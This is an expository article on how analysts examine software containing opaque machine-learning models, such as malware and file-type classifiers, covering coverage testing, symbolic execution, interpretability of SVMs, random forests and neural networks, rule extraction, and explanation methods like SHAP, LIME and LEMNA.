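# Security Analysis of Software That Contains Opaque Machine-Learning Models

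## How a trained model sits inside a program, and what makes it opaque

Security analysis of software means finding out what a program can do, including what its users would not want it to do. For most of the history of computing, the evidence was in code that a programmer could read with enough patience. Many programs now also contain an embedded model, a trained machine-learning model that the program carries or loads and uses to make decisions. The model's behaviour comes from its parameters, numbers that a training procedure adjusted to fit a set of examples. A model is opaque if nobody can work out its behaviour over all inputs by reading those numbers.

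Security software relies heavily on such models. Google uses Magika, a small neural network that identifies file types, to route files from Gmail, Drive and Safe Browsing to the right scanners, and says it handles hundreds of billions of files a week. An analyst who has to vouch for such a program must consider that somebody may have hidden harmful behaviour in or behind the model. Even if nobody has, the standard methods for checking a program lose most of their effectiveness when they reach the model's arithmetic.

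### A mail gateway with a model in it

A mail gateway, for example, is a program that checks messages before they reach a company's mail server. It turns each attachment into a list of numbers, called features, such as the file's size, how random its bytes look, and how often certain strings occur in it. It passes the list to a model, which returns a score between 0 and 1. The gateway delivers the file if the score is below a threshold, say 0.5, and quarantines it otherwise.

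The host program is the ordinary code around the model. It includes the code that extracts features and the code that acts on the score, which may be a single if statement. The inference engine is the code that computes the model's output from its input and its stored numbers, and developers often take it from a library. The stored numbers, which in a neural network are the weights, are in a model file.

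Real systems match this sketch fairly closely. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) presents a scheme that turns a file into 2,568 features (696 for PDFs and other files that are not Windows programs) and a tree-based model trained on 2.6 million files. The model catches 94.48% of the malware in the test set at a threshold that flags 1% of harmless files. Both percentages depend on the threshold, which in the gateway is a constant in the host program, so someone who edits that constant can change what gets through without touching the model.

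Magika is divided in the same way. Its first version read 512 bytes each from the beginning, middle and end of a file and needed only 1 MB for its weights, according to *Magika* (Fratantonio, Invernizzi and colleagues, 2024). Google's *Announcing Magika 1.0* (2025) reports that the host code is now in Rust and that a separate library, ONNX Runtime, runs the model. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) describes three stages in Gmail: a quick scan for known signatures, a routing step that includes Magika, and a specialised scanner for the file type. Magika only affects which scanner examines a file and never judges whether the file is malicious, but a routing mistake can still let malware through.

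The model may also be stored outside the program's own files. In the open-source mail filter Rspamd, an optional neural network trains on the site's own mail and, according to Rspamd's *Neural network module* documentation, is kept in a Redis database that all the filter's scanners share. An analyst who copied only the installed program would miss the model, and a copy of the model might be out of date within a week. The network's output also has no effect until an administrator gives it a weight in a configuration file. A neural-network plugin for SpamAssassin, another mail filter, classifies a message as spam above one threshold and as legitimate below another, and Debian's manual page lists the defaults as 0.6 and 0.4.

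### What an analyst has to find out

In January 2025 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the defence research agency DARPA, the National Security Agency and the Pentagon's research and engineering office named the analyst's task "software understanding". CISA's *Closing the Software Understanding Gap* (2025) defines it as the practice of building and examining software-controlled systems to verify "their functionality, safety, and security across all conditions ...". The definition explicitly includes AI systems.

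A month earlier, Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, had addressed machine learning in its *Software Understanding for National Security (SUNS) Technical Research, Development, and Engineering Roadmap*. Ghormley, Amon and colleagues (2024) write there that software containing machine learning "is still just software", and that the people who depend on it must answer the same questions about it as about any other program. They give the example of an intruder who uses a login backdoor in the program that holds a model, and can then copy the model directly without a clever attack on the model itself. They also argue that people usually have to understand third-party software from the delivered product, since documentation and vendors' assurances are only substitutes. In *Tackling the National Gap in Software Understanding*, written for CISA, Butera and Lai accordingly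 ask manufacturers to design products that outsiders can examine without relying on the source code alone.

The Sandia roadmap excludes attacks specific to machine learning, so it helps more with the host program than with what the model has learned. The principle still applies to the gateway. An analyst can reasonably ask of any mail filter whether it could ever deliver a Windows executable from an unknown sender, even when the answer depends partly on a file of weights.

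### How analysts question ordinary code

Suppose the gateway's author has secretly added a line of code that delivers any attachment without scoring it whenever the message's subject line equals a certain long string. This backdoor doesn't involve the model, and there are four established ways to look for it.

Static analysis means examining a program or file without running it. It covers what the code could do over many inputs at once, and an analyst who reads the delivery code this way will see a second route to delivery. Static analysis is hard to scale. Ghormley and colleagues explain that to reason about more of a program's possible states, a tool has to drop detail about each one, and it then raises false alarms and misses real problems.

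Dynamic analysis means running the program and observing what it does. It gives detailed evidence, but only about the runs that took place. An analyst will see the backdoor only if someone happens to send the subject line that triggers it. Ghormley and colleagues note that most software of interest has more possible states than the universe has atoms.

Symbolic execution has a narrower aim, which is to find an input that reaches a given line of code, if one exists. The tool runs the program on unknowns instead of values and collects the conditions that an input must meet to follow each path. *Symbolic Execution in Practice* (Bailey and Nicholas, 2025) gives the example of a function that doubles a number *x* and does something interesting if the result is 12. The tool records the condition 2*x* = 12 and passes it to a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of constraints.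 The solver returns *x* = 6. The same procedure would find the gateway's secret subject line. *A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques* (Baldoni, Coppa and colleagues, 2016) motivates the method with a similar case, a backdoor around a login check that random testing would almost certainly miss.

With this method, every condition that depends on unknown input can double the number of paths, so *n* conditions give up to 2<sup>*n*</sup> paths, and a loop whose length depends on the input may give infinitely many. Solvers also handle floating-point numbers (the computer's approximate decimals) badly, and Bailey and Nicholas list this as an open problem.

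Concolic testing reduces the work of symbolic execution by using ordinary runs to guide it. *GreyConE* (2022) describes a cycle in which the tool runs the program on real values, records the condition at each branch, negates one of these conditions, and solves for an input that takes the unexplored side of that branch. Because the program has just followed the recorded path, the solver does not need to check that this path is possible.

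Testers commonly measure their progress by coverage, the share of a program's lines or branches that their tests have run. A branch is one of the two ways a choice in the code can go. In ordinary code, a branch that no test has taken is worth investigating because it leads to code that nobody has seen run. A check for the secret subject line would show up as one of these untaken branches.

### Why coverage says little about a model

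If the gateway's model is a neural network, the inference engine runs nearly the same instructions to score an invoice as to score a piece of ransomware. It multiplies the file's features by weights, adds the products, applies a fixed function to each sum and repeats this layer by layer. A kernel support vector machine, which scores a file by its similarity to stored training examples, likewise goes through all of them every time. The two files get different scores because their feature values differ, and a coverage tool would report the inference engine as almost fully tested after the invoice alone.

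*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) measured code coverage and neuron activation in 15 networks, six of which detected malware in PDF files or Android apps. Ten randomly chosen inputs executed 100% of the lines of code for every network. The same inputs activated only 0.3% to 33.1% of the neurons, the small computing units that make up a network. A neuron counted as activated if its output exceeded a chosen cut-off on at least one input. The 100% figure counts lines of Python, which is a coarser measure than counting branches, and much of a network's arithmetic usually happens in underlying libraries. A finer measure would probably lower the figure somewhat, but it would not give an analyst the kind of lead that an untaken branch gives in ordinary code.

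Some networks make choices that depend on the data. For example, ReLU, a common fixed function, replaces negative numbers with zero. Both sides of that choice are harmless arithmetic, so an analyst learns nothing from seeing which side ran. But each choice can double the number of cases symbolic execution has to consider, so 300 neurons that use ReLU allow up to 2<sup>300</sup> combinations, all involving floating-point weights.

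Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage, the share of neurons that a set of tests activates, as a replacement for code coverage that fits neural networks better. Later work such as *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) also bases its measures on neuron activity. *NPC* (2022) raises the main objection, which is that neuron coverage is too coarse because a handful of inputs can activate most neurons while exercising nearly the same decision logic. Results from DeepXplore, Pei and colleagues' testing tool, support this. The full set of PDF test files activated every neuron in the PDF detectors, yet from 2,000 starting files the tool still generated between 789 and 1,253 inputs per detector on which the detectors disagreed, meaning at least one detector was wrong.

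A random forest is a partial exception. It combines the votes of many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no comparisons on features. *WCDT* (2025) describes two ways to put one into a program. The first writes each comparison as an if statement, which the compiler turns into a branch in the machine code. The second stores each tree as data in an array and walks through it with a short loop. *Jump Like A Squirrel* (2026) calls the array form common, while tools such as tl2cgen, the code generator that *InTreeger* (2025) builds on, produce the if-else form. The same forest can therefore look like thousands of branches or one small loop, depending on a choice that doesn't change its behaviour.

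When the trees are written as if-else statements, test coverage is informative again, and a solver can find feature values that lead to any given leaf (the end point of a path through a tree). This helps less as models grow. The model that Joyce and colleagues trained has 500 trees of up to 64 leaves each, or up to 31,500 comparisons. They allowed a leaf to be based on as few as 100 of the 2.6 million training files, so a leaf that tests rarely reach is a normal result of training and not evidence of tampering.

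### Four sources of opacity

People call a model opaque for quite different reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason.

The owner may withhold the model. If the gateway sends its features to a vendor's server and gets back a score, the analyst has black-box access and can only submit inputs and see outputs. This limit comes from a lack of permission, so a copy of the model file would remove it.

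If the developer has compiled or encrypted the model, the analyst has its parameters in some form but cannot readily find or read them. Reverse engineering can often recover them, because the program has to decrypt encrypted parameters before using them, and someone who controls the machine can usually copy them from memory then.

A third kind of opacity remains even with white-box access, where the model's structure and weights are visible. The parameters are too numerous, or mean too little individually, for a person to interpret, and more disclosure by the vendor cannot fix this. The first version of Magika is openly available and tiny by current standards, but its 1 MB of weights is about 250,000 numbers if each takes four bytes, and none of them represents a rule such as "starts like a PDF". Pei and colleagues observe that a network's rules are mostly unknown even to its developers.

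Cryptography can hide behaviour more thoroughly. In the secret subject line example, the author could store only the line's cryptographic hash, a fingerprint that is easy to compute and infeasible to reverse. An analyst could then read the whole check and see that a backdoor exists, but could not work out which subject line triggers it, and neither could a solver. For some backdoors in models, there are proofs, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that an analyst cannot feasibly tell whether a backdoor exists at all.

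### Who could plant something, and where

CISA's examples of supply-chain compromise are the SolarWinds intrusion, the tampering with the XZ Utils library and an infected supplier's tool that halted chip production at TSMC. All of them concern ordinary code. A model adds people to the chain, and for the gateway the list of those who could interfere is as follows:

- A data supplier provides training examples. Magika's came from GitHub and VirusTotal, two services to which the public uploads files, and for scarce file types Google used its Gemini model to generate more. With Rspamd's network, which learns from incoming mail, anybody who can send the site a message is a data supplier in a small way.
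- The trainer runs the training and can shape the result at will.
- A distributor stores the model or passes it on, and could swap or edit it. Provenance, the record of where a model came from and whether anyone has changed it since, is meant to expose this.
- The compiler, in the sense of whoever supplies the tool that turns the model into code, could make that code depart from the model.
- The author of the host program controls everything around the model. This may be a vendor, a rogue employee, or a malware writer who has included a model purely as a hiding place.

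A malicious trainer or distributor could plant an attack in three places. One is the model file, because some formats let it contain code that runs during deserialization, the step that rebuilds the model in memory from its stored file. An attacker who exploits this has control of the gateway before it scores its first attachment. The attack doesn't involve the model's arithmetic, so the usual methods for finding malicious code still apply, provided that analysts treat the model file as a program.

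The host program can also use the model to test for a trigger, the input or circumstance that switches on hidden behaviour. For example, a branch in the gateway could forward the company's mail to an outside address whenever the model's score falls in a certain narrow band. An analyst can find the branch and, unless the author has encrypted it, the payload (here, the forwarding code). But to work out which attachment triggers the forwarding, the analyst has to solve backwards from the score through the model, and symbolic execution does this badly.

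The planted behaviour can also be part of the learned function itself. In that case the host program is clean and the file contains only numbers, but the model gives a low score to any malware that carries a particular pattern of bytes. A data supplier or the trainer could cause this during training, and a distributor could do it afterwards by editing the weights. The gateway then delivers the malware, running the same instructions it runs for an invoice.

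## What can be read from a support vector machine, a random forest and a neural network

An analyst with white-box access to the mail gateway's model can see every number in it, but what they can learn from those numbers depends on the kind of model and its size. *Cyber-Informed Machine Learning*, a blog post from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, lists support vector machines, random forests and neural networks as black boxes, meaning that people can only infer indirectly why they produce a given prediction. That is a fair description of all three at the sizes used in practice, though an analyst can read a very small model of any of these kinds.

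Suppose the gateway used only two features, *a* for how random a file's bytes look and *b* for how many suspicious strings it contains, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The intended rule flags a file when *a* + *b* exceeds 1. Every file is then a point in a square, and the rule flags the half of the square above the diagonal from (0, 1) to (1, 0).

### Support vector machines

A linear support vector machine adds up the features, each multiplied by a weight, and flags the file if the result is positive:

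*f*(*x*) = *w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + … + *w*<sub>*n*</sub>*x*<sub>*n*</sub> + *c*

A weight is how much the score changes when its feature increases by one. The constant *c*, called the bias, sets how large the weighted sum of the features must be for the machine to flag an input. Two weights of 1 and a bias of −1 give *a* + *b* − 1, which shows the intended rule directly. Even with thousands of features, an analyst can go through the weights and check, for instance, that no string typical of malware lowers the score.

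A flat boundary often fails to separate malware from harmless files, so many developers use a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are. With the Gaussian kernel the formula becomes:

*f*(*x*) = α<sub>1</sub>*y*<sub>1</sub> exp(−γ‖*x* − *s*<sub>1</sub>‖²) + … + α<sub>*m*</sub>*y*<sub>*m*</sub> exp(−γ‖*x* − *s*<sub>*m*</sub>‖²) + *c*

Each *s* is a support vector, a training example that the machine has kept. Its label *y* is +1 for malicious and −1 for harmless, its coefficient α sets how much weight it has, and γ sets how quickly its influence fades with distance. The exponential is 1 when the new file matches the support vector and shrinks towards 0 as the distance between them grows.

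A support vector machine for the toy gateway needs only two support vectors, a malicious one at (0.75, 0.75) and a harmless one at (0.25, 0.25), with equal coefficients and no bias. The sign of the score depends on which vector is nearer to the input. The points at equal distance from both form the line *a* + *b* = 1, so the machine implements the intended rule exactly for any γ. No stored number is a weight on *a* or *b*, so an analyst has to do some geometry to recover the rule.

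The sign of the bias shows what the gateway does with a file unlike anything in its training data, because all the exponentials are close to zero far from every support vector. An exception would also be easy to spot. A third support vector near the corner (1, 0), labelled harmless and with a large enough coefficient, would let files near that corner through, and it would look out of place in a list of three.

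### Random forests

With *k* trees that each return 1 for "flag" or 0 for "pass", a random forest decides by majority:

flag if *T*<sub>1</sub>(*x*) + … + *T*<sub>*k*</sub>(*x*) > *k*/2

A tree's parameters are the feature to test at each step, the threshold to compare it with, and the vote at each leaf, all of which have a plain meaning. Boosting, the other common way to combine trees, stores a number at each leaf and adds the numbers up across trees.

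In an example forest of three trees, one flags the file if *a* is above 0.5, another if *b* is above 0.5, and the third if both are above 0.25. The forest flags a file when at least two trees do, so the whole forest reduces to one rule, which flags the file if *a* > 0.5 and *b* > 0.25, or if *a* > 0.25 and *b* > 0.5. These conditions describe two overlapping rectangles whose staircase edge approximates the diagonal boundary of the intended rule. The forest disagrees with that rule on one eighth of the square, which is a lot, but an analyst can see exactly where.

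The forest is also easy to test completely. Its two thresholds per feature divide the square into nine cells, and its answer is the same everywhere within a cell, so testing one file from each cell shows its answer for every possible file.

### Neural networks

In a simple neural network that uses ReLU (negative numbers become zero), each neuron computes:

*output* = ReLU(*w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + … + *w*<sub>*n*</sub>*x*<sub>*n*</sub> + *c*)

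The last layer usually leaves out the ReLU. A weight sets how strongly one neuron's output feeds into another, and a bias sets the point at which the neuron switches on. The toy network has two neurons and flags a file when this value is positive:

*f* = ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1) − 10 ReLU(*a* − *b* − 0.9)

The neuron that computes ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1) implements the intended rule by measuring how far the sum exceeds 1. The other neuron outputs zero unless *a* exceeds *b* by more than 0.9, which happens only when *a* is nearly 1 and *b* is nearly 0. Its output is then multiplied by −10, so it can outweigh the first neuron. A file at (1, 0.05) has a sum of 1.05 and should be blocked, but the network computes 0.05 − 10 × 0.05 = −0.45 and lets it through.

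| File (*a*, *b*) | *a* + *b* | Kernel machine | Forest | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.8) | 1.6 | flag | flag | flag |
| (0.6, 0.3) | 0.9 | pass | flag | pass |
| (0.9, 0.2) | 1.1 | flag | pass | flag |
| (1, 0.05) | 1.05 | flag | pass | pass |

The network follows the rule everywhere except in a thin triangle with corners at (1, 0), (1, 0.091) and (0.95, 0.05), which covers about 0.23% of the square. A hundred test files drawn uniformly at random from the square would all miss the triangle about 80% of the time. But anyone who reads the formula will notice the −10 and ask what that neuron is for.

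That clue is unreliable, because ordinary-looking weights can compute exactly the same exception. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number, and dividing its outgoing weight by the same number, leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. Ten identical neurons with an outgoing weight of −1 each also have the same effect as one with −10. So even here, the size of a weight is a poor guide to its importance.

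### The same models at working size

A kernel machine grows with its training data because standard training makes every example on the wrong side of the boundary a support vector. A machine that misclassifies 5% of 100,000 training files therefore keeps at least 5,000 of them. With the 2,568 features per file that Joyce and colleagues used, that is about 12.8 million stored numbers. Each support vector still describes a real file, and an analyst can find which ones weighed most in a given decision. But an example labelled harmless in a malicious region no longer stands out among the thousands of mislabelled and borderline files the machine has kept.

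Random forests remain easier to read. An analyst can still interpret the threshold in any one comparison, and can search the file to find features that no tree tests, which are guaranteed not to affect the result. But the comparisons become too numerous to interpret in combination. In *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles*, Liu, Mazumder and Radchenko (2025) count 32,000 rules in an ensemble of 500 trees, each six comparisons deep. The malware model that Joyce and colleagues trained can be just as large. If its comparisons were spread evenly over its features, each feature would have about 12 thresholds, and the model would have roughly 13<sup>2568</sup> cells, compared with nine in the toy forest. Liu and colleagues recall that Leo Breiman, who introduced random forests, gave them an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability.

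An analyst might want to know whether certain features of a file guarantee that the gateway flags it, no matter how an attacker changes the rest. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) shows that a computer can check this quickly for a single tree or a single linear model. For ensembles of either kind the problem is coNP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, and most researchers expect that none exists. With trees, the problem becomes easier if the ensemble has only a few of them, but making each tree smaller doesn't help. With linear models, the problem is hard even when only two are combined.

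A neural network is the hardest of the three models to read, but its architecture still limits what it can do. The first version of Magika, for example, reads only three short stretches of a file, so nothing elsewhere in the file can change its answer. The individual weights are harder to interpret. Each neuron in the toy network computes something that can be named, such as "how far the sum exceeds 1", but training doesn't have to produce neurons like that. A network with millions of weights could store the toy exception in a handful of them or spread it over thousands, so tests for planted behaviour look for patterns in the network's internals instead of reading weights one by one.

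### Extracting rules

Since the 1990s researchers have tried to turn trained networks back into rules that people can read. Thrun, then at the University of Bonn, for example, extracted if-then rules by propagating intervals of values through the layers. In the toy network, if *a* and *b* both lie between 0.55 and 1, then *a* + *b* − 1 is at least 0.1. Also, *a* − *b* − 0.9 is at most −0.45, so the neuron behind the exception stays off. This proves the rule "flag if both are at least 0.55" for every point in that box, without any testing. Near the corner (1, 0) the intervals are too wide to decide either way, and the analyst has to cut the box into smaller ones. Each further layer tends to widen the intervals, so large networks need many more cuts.

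The other main approach treats the model as a black box and trains a simpler model, often a decision tree, to imitate its answers. The simpler model is called a surrogate, and its fidelity is the share of inputs on which the two agree. Craven's 1996 thesis *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* is an early example. Surrogates work with any family of model and can be very short. Liu and colleagues extracted 10 rules from their ensemble of 32,000, which predicted household income from survey answers. The full ensemble explained 55% of the variation in income, the 10 rules 50%, and a single small tree 28%.

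The short version can leave out rules that matter to a security analyst. Liu and colleagues choose the rules that together fit the data best on average, and a rule that matters for very few cases barely changes the average. For the toy network, the surrogate "flag if *a* + *b* exceeds 1" has a fidelity of 99.77%, and the exception it omits accounts for the other 0.23%. An error that rare might not matter much in ordinary use, but an attacker who knows where it is can make every file trigger it.

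Exact and minimal rules are hard to extract from a neural network, even in principle. *Control Flow Obfuscation Using Neural Network to Fight Concolic Testing* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2015) summarises two results that Golea published in 1996. Golea showed that it is NP-hard to extract from a trained network the shortest equivalent formula in disjunctive normal form, which is a list of alternatives joined by "or", each containing conditions joined by "and". The sentence that describes the toy forest has this form. It is also NP-hard to find the best rule for a single neuron, either as one set of conditions joined by "and" or as an M-of-N rule, which requires at least M of N conditions to hold. These results help Ma and colleagues, who want to use networks to hide a program's branches from analysts.

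Accepting a longer rule, provided that it is correct, doesn't escape the problem. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025) shows that just checking whether a given rule holds for a ReLU network is co-NP-complete. A false rule always has a short disproof. For example, the file at (1, 0.05) disproves "flag whenever the sum exceeds 1", which anybody can verify in a few steps. The hard part is finding such a file or establishing that none exists.

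All these results concern the worst case. The toy network's neurons have only four on/off combinations, and within each one the output is a linear formula, so an analyst can find the triangle with school algebra and a solver can find it automatically. But the results mean that nobody should expect a general tool that reads any network and returns a short, complete and correct list of rules.

### Explaining one decision

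Feature attribution explains only one decision at a time, by scoring how much each feature contributed to it. LIME, a widely used method, makes many slightly altered copies of the input, collects the model's outputs for them, and fits a simple model to the results, usually a linear one. SHAP, another method, uses Shapley values from game theory. It measures how much the output changes when a feature takes its actual value instead of a baseline value, and averages this change over every combination of actual and baseline values for the other features.

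The toy network flags the file at (0.8, 0.8) with an output of 0.6. From a baseline of (0, 0), raising either feature alone to 0.8 leaves the output at zero, and then raising the other to 0.8 adds 0.6. Each feature's average contribution over the two orders is therefore 0.3. This is a correct account of the decision, and the formula behind it, *a* + *b* − 1, holds exactly for 99.5% of the files that the gateway should flag.

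Deleting the neuron that causes the exception and repeating the calculation again gives 0.3 and 0.3, because that neuron is off at every point the calculation uses. The explanation is therefore identical for the networks with and without the exception. For the file at (1, 0.05), the same method gives about −0.73 to *a* and +0.28 to *b*. That would alarm an analyst, since very random bytes should never count in a file's favour, but an analyst who has that file already knows about the exception.

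*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that attributions from some methods, including SHAP, can be no better than guessing as evidence of what a model does, even close to the input in question. The result holds for model classes as rich as ordinary neural networks. It covers methods whose attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline, and which treat each feature separately when the model has no interactions between features. A positive attribution does not imply that raising the feature would raise the output, and a zero attribution does not imply that the feature is irrelevant.

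Analysts can instead choose a precise question and query the model many times. On the toy network, an analyst could hold *b* at 0.08 and raise *a* step by step. The network starts to flag the file just above 0.92 and stops again just below 0.99, which is a clear sign that something is wrong. The same sweep with *b* at 0.5 shows nothing unusual, so the method finds the problem only if the analyst happens to search along the right line, and a model with thousands of features has a great many lines to try.

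Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, measured how much of a model explanations convey overall by turning the explanations into predictors. For each feature they drew a curve of its effect according to the explanation, then added the curves up and compared the result with the model on unseen data. Averaged over 13 real datasets and four kinds of model, including random forests, kernel support vector machines and neural networks, the SHAP curves accounted for about 80% of the variation in the model's scores, and the LIME curves for 54%. They also point out that no sum of single-feature curves can convey interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on another. A planted exception would probably be an interaction, for example one particular string together with one particular file size, so these explanations would tend to miss it.

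### The case for models that people can read

If explanations of opaque models are this limited, a developer could avoid the problem by using an interpretable model instead. Rudin (2018) makes the best-known argument for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, and defines an interpretable model as one whose form is constrained so that people in the field can use or check it. The model may have very few rules, or it may be monotonic, meaning that raising a given feature can never lower the score. A model that is monotonic in *a* could not produce the toy exception, in which the network, with *b* at 0.08, flags a file whose *a* is 0.95 but passes one whose *a* is 1.

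Rudin argues that explanations of a model "must be wrong" somewhere, because an explanation that matched the model everywhere would make the model unnecessary. An explanation that is right 90% of the time leaves people unsure whether to trust it in a given case. An explanation that imitates a model's outputs can also give the wrong reasons for them. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. Similarly, a surrogate for the gateway's model can reproduce its scores using features that the model does not use.

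Rudin calls it a myth that readable models are much less accurate on structured data, meaning data with meaningful features. According to Rudin, three rules about age and past offences predict reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs. In a project on failures in New York City's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed accuracy by at most 1%, less than the improvement from being able to read the results and fix the data.

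The Software Engineering Institute's post applies the same reasoning to security, advising developers to choose a readable model when a complex one performs little better. It cites a 2018 survey of machine learning on security benchmarks, in which decision trees often performed about as well as neural networks and the gains from complex models were often small. This evidence is somewhat weak, because the benchmarks may be so easy that good models and very good ones get similar scores. *Multi-Granular Discretization for Interpretable Generalization in Precise Cyberattack Identification* (2025) also reports that transparent models have matched deep networks on structured inputs, but adds that intrusion detectors with more than 99% accuracy on standard test sets often falter against modern attacks.

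Newer comparisons do find that readable models perform worse than opaque ones, by varying amounts. In Selbæk and Hammer's study, the opaque models averaged 0.917 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, against 0.900 for a readable model that adds up one curve per feature. They conclude that an accurate opaque model with explanations attached performs well, but acknowledge that their results leave open questions such as whether somebody can audit it. *XNNTab* (2025) compared single decision trees with XGBoost, a popular boosted-tree package, on seven datasets. The single trees scored lower on all seven, narrowly on some (0.735 against 0.750) and by a wide margin on one (0.448 against 0.638). *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) found no stable ranking among seven interpretable methods on 79 classification datasets, so a developer who wants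 a readable model can't simply pick the best type. The methods that aim for very small models also took much longer to train.

Rudin's claim about accuracy is also strongest for structured data, which includes the gateway's hand-made features but not Magika's raw bytes. *Transparent AI* (2025) expects a wider gap on high-dimensional data and subtle patterns. Some recent designs try to get around this by making only the last step readable. The models in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) predict by weighting known examples according to their similarity to the new one, much as a kernel machine does, and come within 0.12 percentage points of a comparable opaque version on 55 datasets. An analyst can see how much each example counted. But a neural network computes the representation used to measure similarity, so an exception planted in that network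 would be as hard to read as before.

In practice, the choice often isn't available. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) notes that for existing or inaccessible systems, explanation after the fact is the only option. Most security analysts are in that position, because somebody else has already chosen the model. A developer who follows Rudin's advice can make the analyst's work much easier if the resulting model is small enough to read, but a developer with something to hide has good reason to choose an opaque one.

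## Opaque models as malware and intrusion detectors

Most analysts encounter an opaque model through its verdicts. When a mail gateway quarantines an attachment, an analyst has to decide whether to release it, whether to look for other messages from the same sender, and what to tell the recipient. A score of 0.93 does not help with these decisions. *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Explainable Malware Analysis* (2026) treats knowing why a program is malicious and knowing whether it is malicious as equally important.

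A reason for the model's verdict helps the analyst decide what to do next, since a file that steals passwords calls for different measures from one that sends spam. The analyst can also show the reason to a manager or customer who has no cause to trust a score. Reasons also help expose mistakes. *Accuracy and Efficiency Trade-Offs in LLM-Based Malware Detection and Explanation* (2025) argues that analysts who can check a model's reasoning are better able to spot false positives.

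Even good detectors raise many false alarms, because most files are harmless. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a detector that catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless items. If there is one attack for every 100 harmless items, about half of the detector's alarms are false. An analyst who gets only the alarm has to investigate each one from scratch.

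### Drebin, a detector that shows its weights

*Drebin* (Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues, 2014) presents an Android malware detector that gives reasons for its decisions. The detector extracts strings from an app's code and from its manifest, the file that declares what the app needs from the phone. These strings include permissions, calls to sensitive functions and network addresses. Each of the roughly 545,000 different strings in the dataset is a feature that is either present or absent. The model is a linear support vector machine, so an app's score is the sum of the weights of the features it contains.

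Drebin explains an alarm by listing the features that added most to the sum and putting them into ready-made sentences, such as "App requests permission to access" followed by the permission. The listed contributions are actual terms of the sum, whereas LIME and SHAP estimate each feature's contribution from outside the model. For FakeInstaller, a malware family that secretly sends text messages to premium-rate numbers, the top two features were the function that sends texts (weight 1.12) and the permission to use it (0.84).

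In a test on 123,453 harmless and 5,560 malicious apps, Drebin detected 94% of the malware and raised false alarms on 1% of the harmless apps. It detected more malware than nine of ten commercial antivirus scanners, but the scanners raised false alarms on at most 0.3% of the harmless apps. Most of Drebin's false alarms were for apps that send texts and read sensitive data. A user who sees the reasons for the alarm can judge whether the app needs to do these things.

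Drebin's explanations list only what raised the score, so they can't show why an app passed. To find out, an analyst has to look at the features that lowered the score. Arp, Quiring and colleagues did this for a linear support vector machine trained on Drebin's features, and found that the address play.google.com was among the five strongest signs of a harmless app. They had combined 10,000 harmless apps from Google's store with 1,000 malicious ones from Chinese app markets, and the model had partly learned to tell the stores apart. When the malicious apps also came from Google's store, the share of malware the model caught fell from 96.4% to 84.6%. Its overall accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, because harmless apps made up most of the test set.

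### Reasons for deep networks

A deep network has no such list of weights to show. Guo, Mu and colleagues (2018), in *LEMNA*, designed an explanation method for deep networks in security. LEMNA works like LIME, but where LIME fits one linear model to the network's answers on altered copies of the input, LEMNA fits a weighted mixture of *K* linear models:

*f*(*x*) = π<sub>1</sub>(β<sub>1</sub>·*x* + ε<sub>1</sub>) + … + π<sub>*K*</sub>(β<sub>*K*</sub>·*x* + ε<sub>*K*</sub>)

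Each β holds one linear model's coefficients, each π is that model's share in the mixture, and each ε is random noise. The mixture can follow a decision boundary that curves near the input. LEMNA also pushes neighbouring features towards similar coefficients, which suits machine code because a byte's meaning depends on the bytes around it. Guo and colleagues tested it on a malware classifier and on a network that finds where functions begin in compiled code. They report that its explanations matched the networks much more closely than those of existing methods, and they used the explanations to find and patch errors.

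*Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (Warnecke, Arp and colleagues, 2019) reached a less favourable conclusion. It compared six explanation methods on four systems: two detectors of Android malware, one of malicious PDFs, and VulDeePecker, which looks for vulnerabilities in source code. LIME, SHAP and LEMNA need only black-box access, while the other three methods use the model's weights. Gradients measures how the output responds to a small change in each feature, and Integrated Gradients adds up these responses along a path from a baseline input to the real one. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score backwards through the layers to divide it among the input features.

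The main test removed the features that an explanation ranked highest and measured how quickly the network's confidence in its original answer fell. A fast fall means that those features mattered to the answer. The table gives averages over the four systems.

| Method | Needs the weights | Confidence as features are removed (lower is better) | Overlap of top features between runs | Seconds per input |
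|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | yes | 0.431 | 100% | 0.3 |
| LRP | yes | 0.454 | 100% | 0.05 |
| LIME | no | 0.582 | 35% | 0.2 |
| Gradients | yes | 0.600 | 100% | 0.005 |
| LEMNA | no | 0.702 | 29% | 180 |
| SHAP | no | 0.823 | 28% | 4.8 |

The black-box explanation methods change their answers between runs because they rely on randomly altered copies of the input. They also fail when no copy changes the verdict. This happens mostly with harmless files, because deleting features soon makes a malicious app look harmless but rarely does the reverse. For one of the Android detectors, more than 65% of the dataset had no usable explanation. These methods are therefore most likely to return nothing when an analyst who suspects a hidden exception wants to know why the detector passed a file.

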